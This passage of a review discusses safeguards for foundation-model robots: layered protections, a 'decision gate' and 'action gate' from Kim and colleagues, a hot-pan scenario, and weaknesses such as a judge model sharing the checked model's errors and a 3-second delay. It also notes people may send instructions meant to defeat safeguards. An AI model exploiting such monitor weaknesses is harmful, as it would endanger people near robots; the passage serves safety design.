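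In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also argue for several layers of protection that take context into account. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they recommend explicit rules in the model's instructions, checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safety. These layers also have to withstand instructions meant to defeat them, because people may misuse robots deliberately.

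*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on safeguards outside the model, for the same reason Tölle and colleagues gave against relying on SafeVLA's training alone. The paper proposes a "decision gate" that rejects inappropriate plans and an "action gate" that enforces physical limits on every command.

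The two gates can also work together. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitoring system could turn the hazard into a moving keep-out region around the child, with a radius of 1 m instead of the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision. The action gate would then steer the robot around the child to a safer place to put the pan down, whereas a simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. Kim and colleagues don't test the complete design.

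Kim and colleagues' argument depends on the safeguards being independent of the model they check. They concede that this is hard when the decision gate is also a foundation model, because both models may have learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. Delay is also a problem, since the judge in HazardArena took about 3 seconds per decision, and a gripper moving at 30 cm/s travels 90 cm in that time. They suggest that the action gate should restrict the robot's movements until the decision gate has finished.
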